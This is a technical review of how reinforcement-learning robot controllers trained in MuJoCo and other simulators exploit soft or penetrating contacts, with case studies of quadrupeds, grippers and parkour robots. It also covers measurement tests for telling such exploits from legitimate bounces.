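Deep penetration can also occur with a poor grip. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes training a small MuJoCo arm to pick up a cube. With a detailed mesh for the gripper, the fingers sank far into the cube but didn't produce enough friction to lift it, even when Frizza operated the arm by hand. Replacing the mesh with plain boxes made the contacts work much better with the same contact and friction parameters. Frizza also switched to a more accurate friction model and made friction stiffer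 relative to the normal force, which slowed the remaining slip.

### Overlapping limbs and sunken feet

There is little evidence that controllers use overlap for stability. Contact between two limbs cannot hold up the whole body, but it can brace the joints. When a forearm presses into the torso, the simulated contact acts as a spring and damper that could steady the arm if its motors jitter. Real robots can also lean one limb on another, but simulated overlap allows postures in which the limbs occupy the same space.

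Some of Frizza's training runs crashed because the simulation produced infinite or undefined numbers. MuJoCo's recordings of the last 100 time steps before these crashes showed the arm passing into itself. Frizza had earlier made the gripper's contacts very stiff to stop the fingers from sinking into objects, which probably increased the forces during self-intersection.

Frizza then ended an episode whenever the arm touched itself, which helped a lot, but occasional crashes continued. Later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the block against the robot's base until the block shot out at high speed. After improving the gripper's shape and friction, Frizza could return solref and solimp to their defaults, and the crashes became rare. The controller learned to lift the cube only after Frizza also lowered the motor gains to reduce jitter.

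Frizza was glad to stop the controller from learning self-intersection, but the account does not show that self-intersection earned any reward. The arm was not lifting the cube at the time, and an arm moving almost at random can run into itself without earning reward. Ending the episode removes the behaviour whether or not it was rewarded.

Sinking a foot into a flat simulated floor does not brace it sideways, because the contact normal points straight up at any depth. The greatest resistance to tipping is the robot's weight times the distance from the weight's line of action to the edge of the foot. For a 500 N robot whose toes are 12 cm ahead of that line, the limit is 60 N·m on a hard floor and about the same on a soft one. However, a soft floor shifts the load from heel to toe more gradually, and its damping can settle a rocking body. If the floor consists of boxes or an uneven mesh,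 the shortest way out of the floor may be sideways, and a sunken foot could then brace against the ground.

The closest measurements are of objects rather than feet. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, placed objects up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushed the objects out and they came to rest before the controller acted, so the controller could not exploit the overlap. It succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes that began with overlap and 94.8% of the 270 that began without it, so the initial overlap made little difference. A walking robot, however, could learn to press its feet into the floor at every step.

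## Does training with soft contact help or harm the controller?

Soft contact can help a controller if the softness matches a real material, or if training removes it before the end. It harms the controller when the simulated ground returns energy that a real floor would absorb, and this increases the reward. The clearest evidence comes from a quadruped that learned to bounce on a springy floor and fell over on a hard one. But the springy floor had almost no damping, so the result doesn't show that all soft contact is harmful.

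### Why researchers soften contacts

Rubber feet and silicone fingertips deform, so a rigid model is also inaccurate for them. For the quadruped RAMbi, researchers built a nonlinear spring-and-damper contact model and fitted its sideways forces to walking experiments. Simulations using this model resembled reality much more closely than those using a rigid, no-slip contact model.

Training on ground that is too hard can also fail. Vyas (2026) warns in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* that locomotion methods trained with rigid contact are ineffective on soft ground such as lunar soil, where the robot may become unstable.

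A robot that will walk on both soft and rigid ground can train on both. Researchers using the RaiSim simulator varied the ground's stiffness, damping and friction during reinforcement learning. Their quadruped walked stably on simulated soft terrain and still performed well on rigid ground. Varying the ground should also make it harder for a controller to exploit a spurious bounce reliably, because timing that gains energy on one floor may lose it on another.

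Softness may also make a good controller easier to find. On a hard floor, a foot gets full support if it touches the ground and none if it misses by a millimetre, so a tiny change in the controller can turn a step into a stumble. If the force grows gradually with depth, a slightly better step earns a slightly higher reward, which the learning algorithm can use to keep improving the controller. Stiff contact makes even simple prediction harder. Neural networks trained to predict the next velocity of a mass falling onto a spring-like floor did much worse when the spring was 25 times stiffer.

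Researchers can try to get this benefit without keeping the error by softening contacts early in training and hardening them later. MuJoCo's option to override all contact parameters allows this. Lowering the time constant from 0.1 s at the start to the default 0.02 s would cut the penetration depth of a 1 m/s landing from 37 mm to 7.4 mm. A gait that depended on sinking 37 mm would lose its advantage, but one that depended on sinking 7 mm would not.

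### When the reward rises with the error

According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, contact settings that are not stiff enough strongly increase the gap between MuJoCo-type simulations and reality. A controller exploits this error if it earns more reward because of it. A wider gap does not prove exploitation, since a controller may fail on a real floor because it never trained on one like it.

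An earlier project on bounding quadrupeds, *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021), comes closer to showing this. In the first stage of training, the reward did not encourage gentle landings, and the robot's feet hit the ground hard every time. The researchers report that such controllers can do well in simulation but perform poorly on the real robot, because they use hard impacts to exploit weaknesses in the contact model. In the next stage, the researchers rewarded smooth contact.

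Gentle landings reduce the harm from training with soft contact because they depend less on how the simulator handles an impact. With MuJoCo's default contact, for example, a body landing at 0.2 m/s sinks only 1.5 mm, a fifth of the depth at 1 m/s.

### A quadruped trained on different kinds of ground

*Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2025) compared contact models directly. It used a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in the controller's actions would change the outcome.

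In the first version, a simulated quadruped earned reward mainly for moving forward at about 1 m/s, with smaller rewards for keeping its body at the right height and upright. Each episode lasted up to 10 s but ended early if the body dropped below 25 cm. The team trained controllers with five random seeds for each of these contact models:

- a penalty spring with a damper
- hard contact, with and without an estimate of the exact moment of impact
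- a smoothed version of hard contact

The smoothed model uses a hard-contact solver but multiplies the contact impulse by

factor = 1 / (1 + exp(−κδ))

Here δ is the penetration depth, which is negative when the foot is above the ground, and κ controls how sharply the ground begins to push. With κ = 100 per metre, the factor is 0.27 when the foot is 1 cm above the ground, 0.5 at the surface and 0.73 at a depth of 1 cm. With κ = 1,000, the factor covers the same range within 1 mm of the surface. The team tried training with κ fixed at 100 and with κ raised from 100 to 1,000 during training.

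| Contact model in training | Reward in training | Mean penetration | Behaviour under hard contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | Highest | Largest | Fell after a few time steps |
| Hard | Similar to smoothed | Smaller, especially with the impact estimate | Walked, sometimes with erratic foot placement |
| Smoothed | Similar to hard | Small if κ is large enough | Walked smoothly |

The robot trained with spring contact moved in trampoline-like jumps. The team attributes its higher reward to these jumps, but could not stiffen the springs because that made training unstable.

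In the 2025 version, the spring-trained controller again failed on hard ground, but it did not earn the highest reward. Its score fell 85%, from 2,231 on springs to 325 under hard contact. The controller trained with smoothed contact scored 2,255 under hard contact, slightly more than the spring-trained controller scored on springs. Training on soft ground can therefore make a controller fail on hard ground even when it gives no advantage over the best alternative.

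The trampoline gait is better evidence of exploitation than the fall, because the robot used the rebound and earned more reward for it in the first version. The fall alone would not prove exploitation, since a sudden change of ground can upset a controller that never used the error. The replay tested the controller in another simulator rather than on a real floor, but a controller that falls within a few steps of simulated hard contact is a poor candidate for a real robot.

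### How springy was the soft floor?

The first version used a stiffness of 12,000 and a damping of 3. If these are in N/m and N·s/m and the damper is linear, the floor was almost perfectly elastic. With a 5 kg load on one such contact, the damping ratio is 0.006, so ignoring gravity, a load landing at 1 m/s sinks about 20 mm and rebounds with 96% of its kinetic energy. With MuJoCo's default contact, the same load sinks 7.4 mm and rebounds with 2% of its kinetic energy.

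The experiment is therefore better evidence about springy ground than about soft ground in general. MuJoCo's default contact would not provide the same bounce, but its contact force depends on the load, which leaves another way to gain energy. Varying the damping at a fixed stiffness would show whether the jumping gait needs a soft floor or only an elastic one.

The smoothed model also makes an obvious physical error: the ground pushes on feet that have not reached it. The controllers trained with it still walked under hard contact, probably because the solver starts from the impulse needed to stop the foot and applies only part of it. This partial impulse can slow a foot too early or let it sink, but it does not store energy and throw the foot back up as a compressed spring would.

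The team also compared their training algorithm, which uses the simulator's derivatives, with PPO, which does not. Both reached nearly identical final rewards when tested under hard contact, although PPO needed more simulated experience. Controllers trained directly on hard ground also learned to walk, but less well. According to *Differentiable Contact Unlocks Real-World Locomotion Control*, a Tech Briefs item about the work, hard contact led to highly suboptimal behaviour with the derivative-based method.

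### From simulation to real legs

In the first version of their quadruped study, Schwarke and colleagues left tests on a real robot for future work. *DiffSim2Real* (Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues, 2024) then reported that a controller trained only in a differentiable simulator had made a real quadruped walk, and named the smooth contact model as a key factor. In the 2025 version of the quadruped study, Schwarke and colleagues ran a controller on a real ANYmal without further training. The robot's joints moved much as they had in both the smoothed and the hard simulation.

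Another approach keeps the simplification out of the simulated motion. Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, used a simplified, smooth model to guide learning and a more precise simulator to keep the robot's state accurate. *Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients*, the project page for a set of extensions to MuJoCo, describes a related method in which the learning algorithm receives information as if nearby bodies were already pushing on each other, but no such force acts on the simulated bodies. The controller cannot use this force to bounce because it exists only in the learning signal, but that signal can still steer the search for a better controller in the wrong direction.

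More recently, *DiffContact* (2026) reported that controllers trained with the derivatives of contact forces ran on a real 45 kg quadruped without fine-tuning. Training the trotting controller took 100,000 simulated control steps, or 108 s on a desktop computer. A version trained with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0 also trotted on a surface coated with boric acid, where the coefficient was only about 0.25. These results show that contact models built for this kind of training can produce controllers that work on real ground. The hardware trials tested only controllers trained with the new method, so they don't show how a controller trained with ordinary soft contact would have performed.

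### Three soft fingers pushing a cylinder

A MuJoCo experiment shows that a controller can work on real hardware even if its simulated contacts are soft and only roughly correct. Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, used three small robot arms as fingers to push a 0.34 kg cylinder around a table. Silicone covered the fingertips, so the real contacts were soft too.

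The team recorded the arms both moving freely and touching, pushing and sliding the cylinder. They then adjusted the simulator's friction, contact softness, damping and inertia to fit the recordings. They trained the controller entirely in simulation. Its reward increased as the cylinder approached its target and as the fingers approached the cylinder, and decreased when motor torques were large. The reward did not penalize penetration.

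The team tested each controller ten times by moving the target outward in a spiral and then around a circle of 4 cm radius. They also tested two controllers that had trained with the wrong mass, one with it fixed at 0.4 kg and the other with it varied randomly around 0.4 kg. All three controllers had to push the real 0.34 kg cylinder.

| Mass during training | Mean distance from target, simulation | Mean distance from target, hardware |
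|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg | 2.1 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.4 kg | 2.65 cm | 3.4 cm |
| 0.4 kg with random variation | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

The error was 11% larger on hardware than in simulation with the correct mass, and 28% larger with the fixed wrong mass. Lowrey and colleagues suggest that controllers overfit to a particular model and exploit its details. Random variation appears to have reduced this. But the experiment varied mass, not softness, so it doesn't show how accurate the contact parameters had to be.

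The team writes that the fitting had not identified the soft-contact parameters accurately. Simulated and measured forces agreed when the finger was not touching the cylinder, and matched closely but less exactly during contact. The controller probably still worked because it had access to the cylinder's position and could correct its pushes 2,000 times a second. A steady push also transmits the motor's force whether the finger sinks in by one millimetre or two. The reward gave no credit for a bounce, and an unexpected bounce could knock the cylinder off course.

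Later research has tried to measure contact parameters better or to reduce the reward for overlap. *Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients* describes fitting a simulated cube to recordings of a real one thrown onto a table. MuJoCo then predicted the real trajectories accurately. IndustReal, which trained controllers for assembly, gave less weight to training episodes in which parts overlapped.

### Obstacles that a robot can pass through

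Some researchers let a robot penetrate obstacles on purpose. In *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023), a quadruped first practised on obstacles that its body could pass through, so a failed attempt did not leave it stuck in front of one. Because the obstacles did not push back, the robot could not gain speed from them as it could from a compressed spring. To discourage it from walking straight through, the team reduced its reward according to how much of its body was inside an obstacle and how deeply.

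A robot could reduce that total penalty by sprinting through an obstacle, because it would spend less time inside. The team therefore multiplied the penalty by forward speed. For a robot passing through a 50 cm obstacle at constant depth, this makes the total penalty the same at 2 m/s as at 0.5 m/s, instead of a quarter as large. A robot accumulates no penalty while stopped inside an obstacle, so the rest of the reward has to encourage it to keep moving.

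If a robot's average penetration reward in its last episode was above a threshold, its next obstacles became harder; otherwise, they became easier. Once learning had nearly levelled off, the team made the obstacles solid and continued training. They say penetration was then impossible, though an engine with fixed time steps can still leave small overlaps. Solid obstacles removed any benefit from passing through them, so a controller that still relied on doing so would have had to learn a different behavior.

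Other parkour researchers questioned whether the soft stage was worth the trouble. *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023) calls the curriculum complex and reports jumps across gaps up to twice the robot's length and onto obstacles twice its height. It says competing robots of the same period managed no more than 1.5 times either dimension. These results show that a robot can learn demanding jumps without a soft stage, but not that the soft stage limited the jumps, because the projects differed in more than their treatment of obstacles. *PIE* (2024) objects that the method relies on the exact geometry of each simulated obstacle, which makes it hard to apply to terrain that geometry alone cannot describe.

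A penetration penalty can also keep a robot away from risky parts of solid terrain. The robot in *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) tended to exploit edges when leaping, which made success sensitive to small motor errors. The researchers added virtual obstacles and attached a mesh of points to each part of the robot's body. They multiplied the depth of each point inside an obstacle by its speed, summed the products, and subtracted 0.005 times the sum from the reward. The formula uses speed in any direction, so moving backwards through an obstacle also reduces the reward.

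### Which kinds of softness can a controller exploit?

For walking and jumping, the danger depends more on how much energy a contact returns than on how far the foot sinks. A shallow elastic contact can return nearly all the energy of a landing, while a deep but well-damped one absorbs most of it. Users who want softer contacts in MuJoCo should therefore lengthen the time constant, keep the damping ratio at 1 or above unless measurements show that the real material bounces more, and use a short enough time step.

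Damping gives much less protection in insertion tasks, because a peg that sinks into the wall gains room to tilt even if the contact returns no energy. For these tasks, the designer has to limit the overlap itself or penalize it in the reward. In the pushing task, neither a bounce nor a deeper overlap brought the cylinder closer to its target, so these contact errors were mostly harmless.

Hardening the contacts before the end of training helps in both cases, if the final settings are realistic for the task. MuJoCo's defaults may be hard enough for a robot that walks gently, but an insertion with half a millimetre of clearance needs much harder contact. If the real surface is soft, training should end with that surface's measured stiffness and damping, because a controller adapted to perfectly rigid ground may do badly on lunar soil.

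## How can an exploited contact be told from a legitimate bounce?

Researchers can rarely tell from a video whether a controller is exploiting a contact, because the push may last a single time step. They have to measure the contact, then change the simulated physics and see whether the controller keeps its advantage. An energy balance or a shorter time step can reveal energy that the simulator created, but researchers need measurements of real impacts to show that a simulated contact is softer or springier than the real material.

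### Penetration depth and force

The easiest test is to log the depth and normal force of every contact. In MuJoCo, `mjData.contact[i].dist` holds the signed distance, and `mj_contactForce` returns the force with the normal component first. MuJoCo also stores constraint violations in `efc_pos` and constraint forces in `efc_force`. The default friction model splits each contact's force over several entries of `efc_force`, so the user must sum them to get the normal force. After `mj_step`, these values describe the state before the step, while the positions and velocities have already been updated.

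The log must cover every physics step because camera frames can miss a sudden change in speed. In one of the robot benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited, a can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single 4 ms step between two camera frames.

Contact force can be compared with body weight, but no fixed multiple of body weight separates an exploit from a legitimate bounce. By the one-contact equation, a loose block that lands at 1 m/s on MuJoCo's default contact feels a force of about 11 times its weight at first touch, without any exploit. The average force is a more useful test. A robot in a steady gait ends each full stride with the same vertical speed it started with, so the average vertical force from the floor over that stride must equal the robot's weight. If the average is lower and the robot still stays up, something other than the floor is holding it up. This measurement would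 have helped the PyBullet users whose robots flew.

Depth is easier to judge, because the landing speed predicts it. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, a loose body sinks about 7.4 mm for each metre per second of landing speed. A foot that regularly sinks much deeper may be landing on an edge, or the leg may be pressing it in.

Zhou and colleagues automated this kind of search with SimuGuard, software that detects jumps in an object's velocity of at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4 ms step. A jump counts only if the object is travelling at over 0.5 m/s and touched something within the previous 40 ms. The object must then travel at least 4 cm and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container. SimuGuard discards the event if a fall or a push passed on from the robot explains the speed.

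Five robotics engineers checked the results. On the can task, they judged 37 of 40 flagged clips implausible, and none of 20 deliberately difficult counterexamples. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were correct. Contact depth helped separate correct flags from false ones. On one of these benchmarks, 8 of 62 flags were correct for events with contacts shallower than 3 mm, compared with 24 of 38 for events with deeper contacts.

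A simulator can report an overlap that doesn't exist. When the cans shot out of their basket, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm. But in the 35 episodes the team traced, the two shapes were a median 15 mm apart at the start of that time step, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step. A fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1 made its distance calculation fail on small pieces of the thin basket wall. When the team recomputed 20 of the false contacts with the smaller threshold from a later version, all 20 disappeared. A researcher who finds a deep overlap should therefore recompute the distance from the recorded positions before blaming how hard the simulator pushes shapes apart.

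### Energy and motor work

A large force is harmless if the contact takes out more energy than it puts in. The balance to check is

change in energy = motor work + contact work − losses in joints and air

With its energy option on, MuJoCo stores potential and kinetic energy in `mjData.energy`. Motor work is the sum over all steps of the motor forces in `mjData.qfrc_actuator` times the joint velocities in `mjData.qvel` times the step length. Replacing the motor forces with `mjData.qfrc_constraint` gives the work of all constraints, including joint limits. The stored energy leaves out the energy in compressed contacts, so it dips while a foot is down, and only the values before touchdown and after release are comparable.

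The calculated energy change depends on which velocity is multiplied by the impulse. In the earlier example of the undamped spring, a force of 225 N acting for 0.01 s changed the velocity from 1 m/s downward to 1.25 m/s upward. Multiplying the impulse of 2.25 N·s by the average of the two velocities, 0.125 m/s upward, gives the correct gain of 0.28 J. Using the velocity before the push gives a loss of 2.25 J, and using the velocity after it gives a gain of 2.8 J.

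On a motionless floor, the contact's total work from touchdown to release should be zero or negative, however hard the legs push. A positive total means the simulator supplied energy. This test detects the extra energy that MuJoCo's contact can return when the motor load changes. The surplus was 0.12 J in the earlier example, and shortening the time step would not eliminate it.

The energy balance can also drift without contact. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulators with motion-capture recordings of simple experiments. A simulated pendulum that should have conserved energy lost 3.4% of it in Isaac Sim and 2.2% in Newton, and gained 4.1% in Genesis. Simulating the robot in mid-air before testing contact shows how much of an apparent energy gain comes from this drift.

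An energy balance misses two kinds of exploit. It does not flag a simulated floor that returns exactly the energy it absorbed, even if the real floor would return less. It also does not flag a peg that slips into a hole by sinking into the wall, because this takes no extra energy.

### Dropping a passive body

A researcher can measure how springy the simulated floor is by dropping a loose body with the robot's contact settings, without the controller. The drop height should reproduce the robot's landing speed, about 5 cm for 1 m/s or 20 cm for 2 m/s. The rebound gives the simulated coefficient of restitution. If that is far above the real material's value, the controller could have learned to use the extra bounce.

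A single drop is not enough, because the rebound speed depends on when in the time step the block lands. With a 10 ms step, the undamped spring returned the block at anything from 0.80 to 1.25 m/s. Dropping the block from heights that differ by fractions of the distance it travels in one step will reveal this spread.

A passive drop cannot reproduce the effect of a motor that pushes at the right moment. This is a serious limitation in MuJoCo because the contact force depends on the load. Repeating the drop with a constant downward force, and then with one that changes during contact, partly reduces this limitation.

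If the log shows deep overlaps, the researcher can also place one body inside another and release it from rest. Zhou and colleagues pushed a 10 g can straight down into the floor of its basket and measured its highest speed over the next 0.1 s.

| Engine and setting | From 10 mm deep | From 20 mm deep |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as the benchmark used it | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default contact | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
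| Bullet, default contact | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, error reduction raised to 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

PhysX produced the weakest bounce of any engine at 10 mm of penetration, but at 20 mm its bounce was four times as strong as default MuJoCo's, so a test at 10 mm alone would have missed the problem. The hand calculation for a single MuJoCo contact gives only 0.37 m/s from 20 mm, which is another reason to test the actual shapes.

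### A shorter time step

Next, the researcher runs the same controller with half the time step. Any energy added by numerical integration should shrink sharply. For example, suppose the 1 kg block on the 22,500 N/m spring starts at the surface, moving down at 1 m/s. With a 10 ms step, it gets one push and leaves at 1.25 m/s, a 56% gain in energy. With a 5 ms step, it gets four smaller pushes and leaves at about 1.02 m/s, a gain of about 5%. Over all starting heights, the energy change ranges from −36% to +56% with the 10 ms step, but only about 5% either way with the 5 ms step.

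Halving the timestep again, to 2.5 ms, still leaves a gain of about 3% from the same starting height. Single landings converge unevenly as the timestep shrinks, so average speed over many episodes is a better measure of a gait than one trajectory.

Shortening the timestep does not remove a rebound caused by the damping ratio. In continuous time, a MuJoCo contact with a damping ratio of 0.3 returns about 45% of the approach speed, and a shorter step only brings the simulation closer to that figure. This test can therefore detect energy added by numerical error, but not a contact that is unrealistically soft.

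The shorter step must not change anything else. The controller should still choose a new command at the same interval, so if the step is halved, it holds each command for twice as many steps. Contact settings can also change unnoticed. In ODE, the user has to adjust ERP and CFM to keep the stiffness the same. In MuJoCo, the safety minimum raises a requested time constant of 3 ms to 4 ms at a 2 ms step, but leaves it at 3 ms at a 1 ms step.

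### Changing one contact setting at the right moment

A small change at the start of an episode can alter everything that follows, including legitimate landings. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by replaying the recorded motor commands exactly and changing one setting 0.1 s before the suspicious event. PhysX could not restore a saved state precisely once bodies were touching, so they had to start each replay from the first step.

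In the main comparison, the speed at which PhysX could push the ejected object out of an overlap was capped until 0.2 s after the event. With the cap, 21 of one controller's 40 failures with a suspicious push became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with such a push became failures. The cap changed none of 133 episodes without a suspicious push.

A test for exploitation should look for lost successes like those ten, because the original successes depended on the spurious push. They do not show that the controller had learned to use the push, since an ejected can will sometimes fall back into the basket by luck. If the controller had learned to use it, the same push would recur across episodes and become more frequent as the reward rose in training.

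Leaving the cap on for whole episodes gave misleading results because the controller had to work in physics it had never trained in. On one task, success fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of 20 episodes had contained a suspicious push.

### Another engine

A gait that depends on one engine's contact rule should lose its advantage in an engine with a different rule. The quadruped trained with spring contact fell when its gait was replayed under hard contact.

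But engines give different results even for objects that no controller moves. *RFW-W* (2026) reports drop tests of 2,257 objects in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim, with the same collision shapes and physical properties. Each object fell from three heights in five orientations, and passed if enough trials stayed within limits on displacement, rotation and penetration. All four engines gave the same result for 80.77% of the objects. MuJoCo and Genesis matched most often, on 94.20%. Genesis World's soft solver follows MuJoCo's contact parameters, so a behavior that survives a move between these two engines gives little evidence that it doesn't depend on the contact model.

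A controller can also fail in the second engine for reasons unrelated to the bounce:

- Friction coefficients may not carry over. When Acosta, Yang and Posa fitted three engines to the same tossed cube in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, the best coefficient was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The measured value was 0.18.
- Motors may respond differently. A motor resists sudden joint movement through its gearbox, and Bullet had no built-in way to model this at the time. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments on how this resistance affects a real robot arm's speed after an impact.
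- Delays may differ. In their tests with a jumping robot, Acosta and his co-authors replayed the torques measured at the motors because these lagged behind the commands.

When a suspect controller is tested in a second physics engine, a controller that lands gently is a good comparison. If both fail, the more likely cause is the conversion between engines. If only the suspect fails, the researcher can change just the contact settings and test it again.

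### Recorded impacts

None of these tests can show whether a real floor would bounce the robot the same way. Acosta, Yang and Posa compared simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted each engine's stiffness, damping and friction to match the recorded motion as closely as possible. The real cube bounced little, with an estimated coefficient of restitution of 0.125.

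| Engine | Mean position error, share of cube width | Mean rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° |

Drake and Bullet produced less bounce than the real cube. MuJoCo was more elastic, with softer impacts and deeper penetration. Its best-fitting stiffness of 3,300 and damping of 45 give a damping ratio of about 0.39. Such a contact returns about 37% of the approach speed in a head-on landing by the one-contact formula, three times the estimate for the real cube. The team could reduce the bounce in single tosses but found no setting that improved the average over all of them. Fitting a whole trajectory can therefore leave a contact too springy if the extra bounce makes up for errors elsewhere, such as in friction.

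The simulations ran at 1,480 steps per second, and shorter steps did not improve any engine's predictions. The time-step test would therefore not have detected MuJoCo's excess bounce.

The same team compared simulations with 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 ms around each landing. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well. The best contact settings were much softer than those for the cube, which the team attributes partly to the rubber pads on Cassie's feet. The real impacts lasted tens of milliseconds. A simulated foot that sinks in and springs back a little may therefore be realistic, and a test that flags every soft landing as an exploit would raise false alarms.

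These jumps are less informative about rebound. MuJoCo's accuracy hardly depended on the stiffness setting, probably because damping supplied most of the force in such a short window. To show how much energy the contact returns, a recording has to continue until the foot leaves the ground.

More recent measurements suggest that simulators still have difficulty reproducing fast bounces. Wang and colleagues recorded 20 real trials of each experiment and gave the simulators the measured friction and restitution, but left other settings at their defaults. For a plastic block falling onto a slope, the simulators' errors were 1.3 to 1.8 times the usual variation between real trials. For a bouncing rubber ball, the best simulator's error was 15.6 times that variation. The error measure does not distinguish too much bounce from too little. The simulators ran at 180 steps per second, so part of the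 error may come from the time step.

### Correcting contacts with real data

If the simulated bounce is wrong, researchers can fit the contact parameters to recordings. Huang, Luo and colleagues did this for MuJoCo in *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), using three recordings of one cube sliding into another. An algorithm tried different values of solref, solimp and friction and kept those that best reproduced the cubes' motion. On 14 new recordings, the average error, which combines position and rotation, fell from 1.14 to 0.73. The remaining error may mean that no values of these parameters fully reproduce the real contact.

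The data also limit what we can learn about bounces from the fit. The cubes slid across a table, so the data include little vertical rebound. The cameras took 60 pictures a second, about one every 17 ms, which is too slow to follow a hard impact. The recordings show where the cubes went after an impact, but several combinations of penetration depth and force could have produced the same motion.

Penetration depth can be badly wrong even when a grasp succeeds. In a sponge-grasping test in *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) with a fitted contact model, the simulated hand held the sponge while reaching up to 36 mm into it. Lowering the friction coefficient from 3.0 to 1.2 reduced the maximum depth only to 33 mm. A real sponge does compress, but the benchmark's documentation warns that a successful grasp does not confirm that the simulated stiffness is correct.

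Other researchers correct the predicted motion instead of the contact settings. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated robot-hand movements, then on real movements with touch sensors in the fingertips. For single objects, 73.7% of its predictions ended within 5 cm of the object's real final position, compared with 52.6% for a network trained only on real data. With several objects, the figures were 64.7% and 47.1%.

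The network records contact only as present or absent. It can help predict whether a grasp will work on the real robot, but it outputs no force or penetration depth that a researcher could compare with a suspicious push. Its errors also build up when contacts change often, as they do in a running gait.
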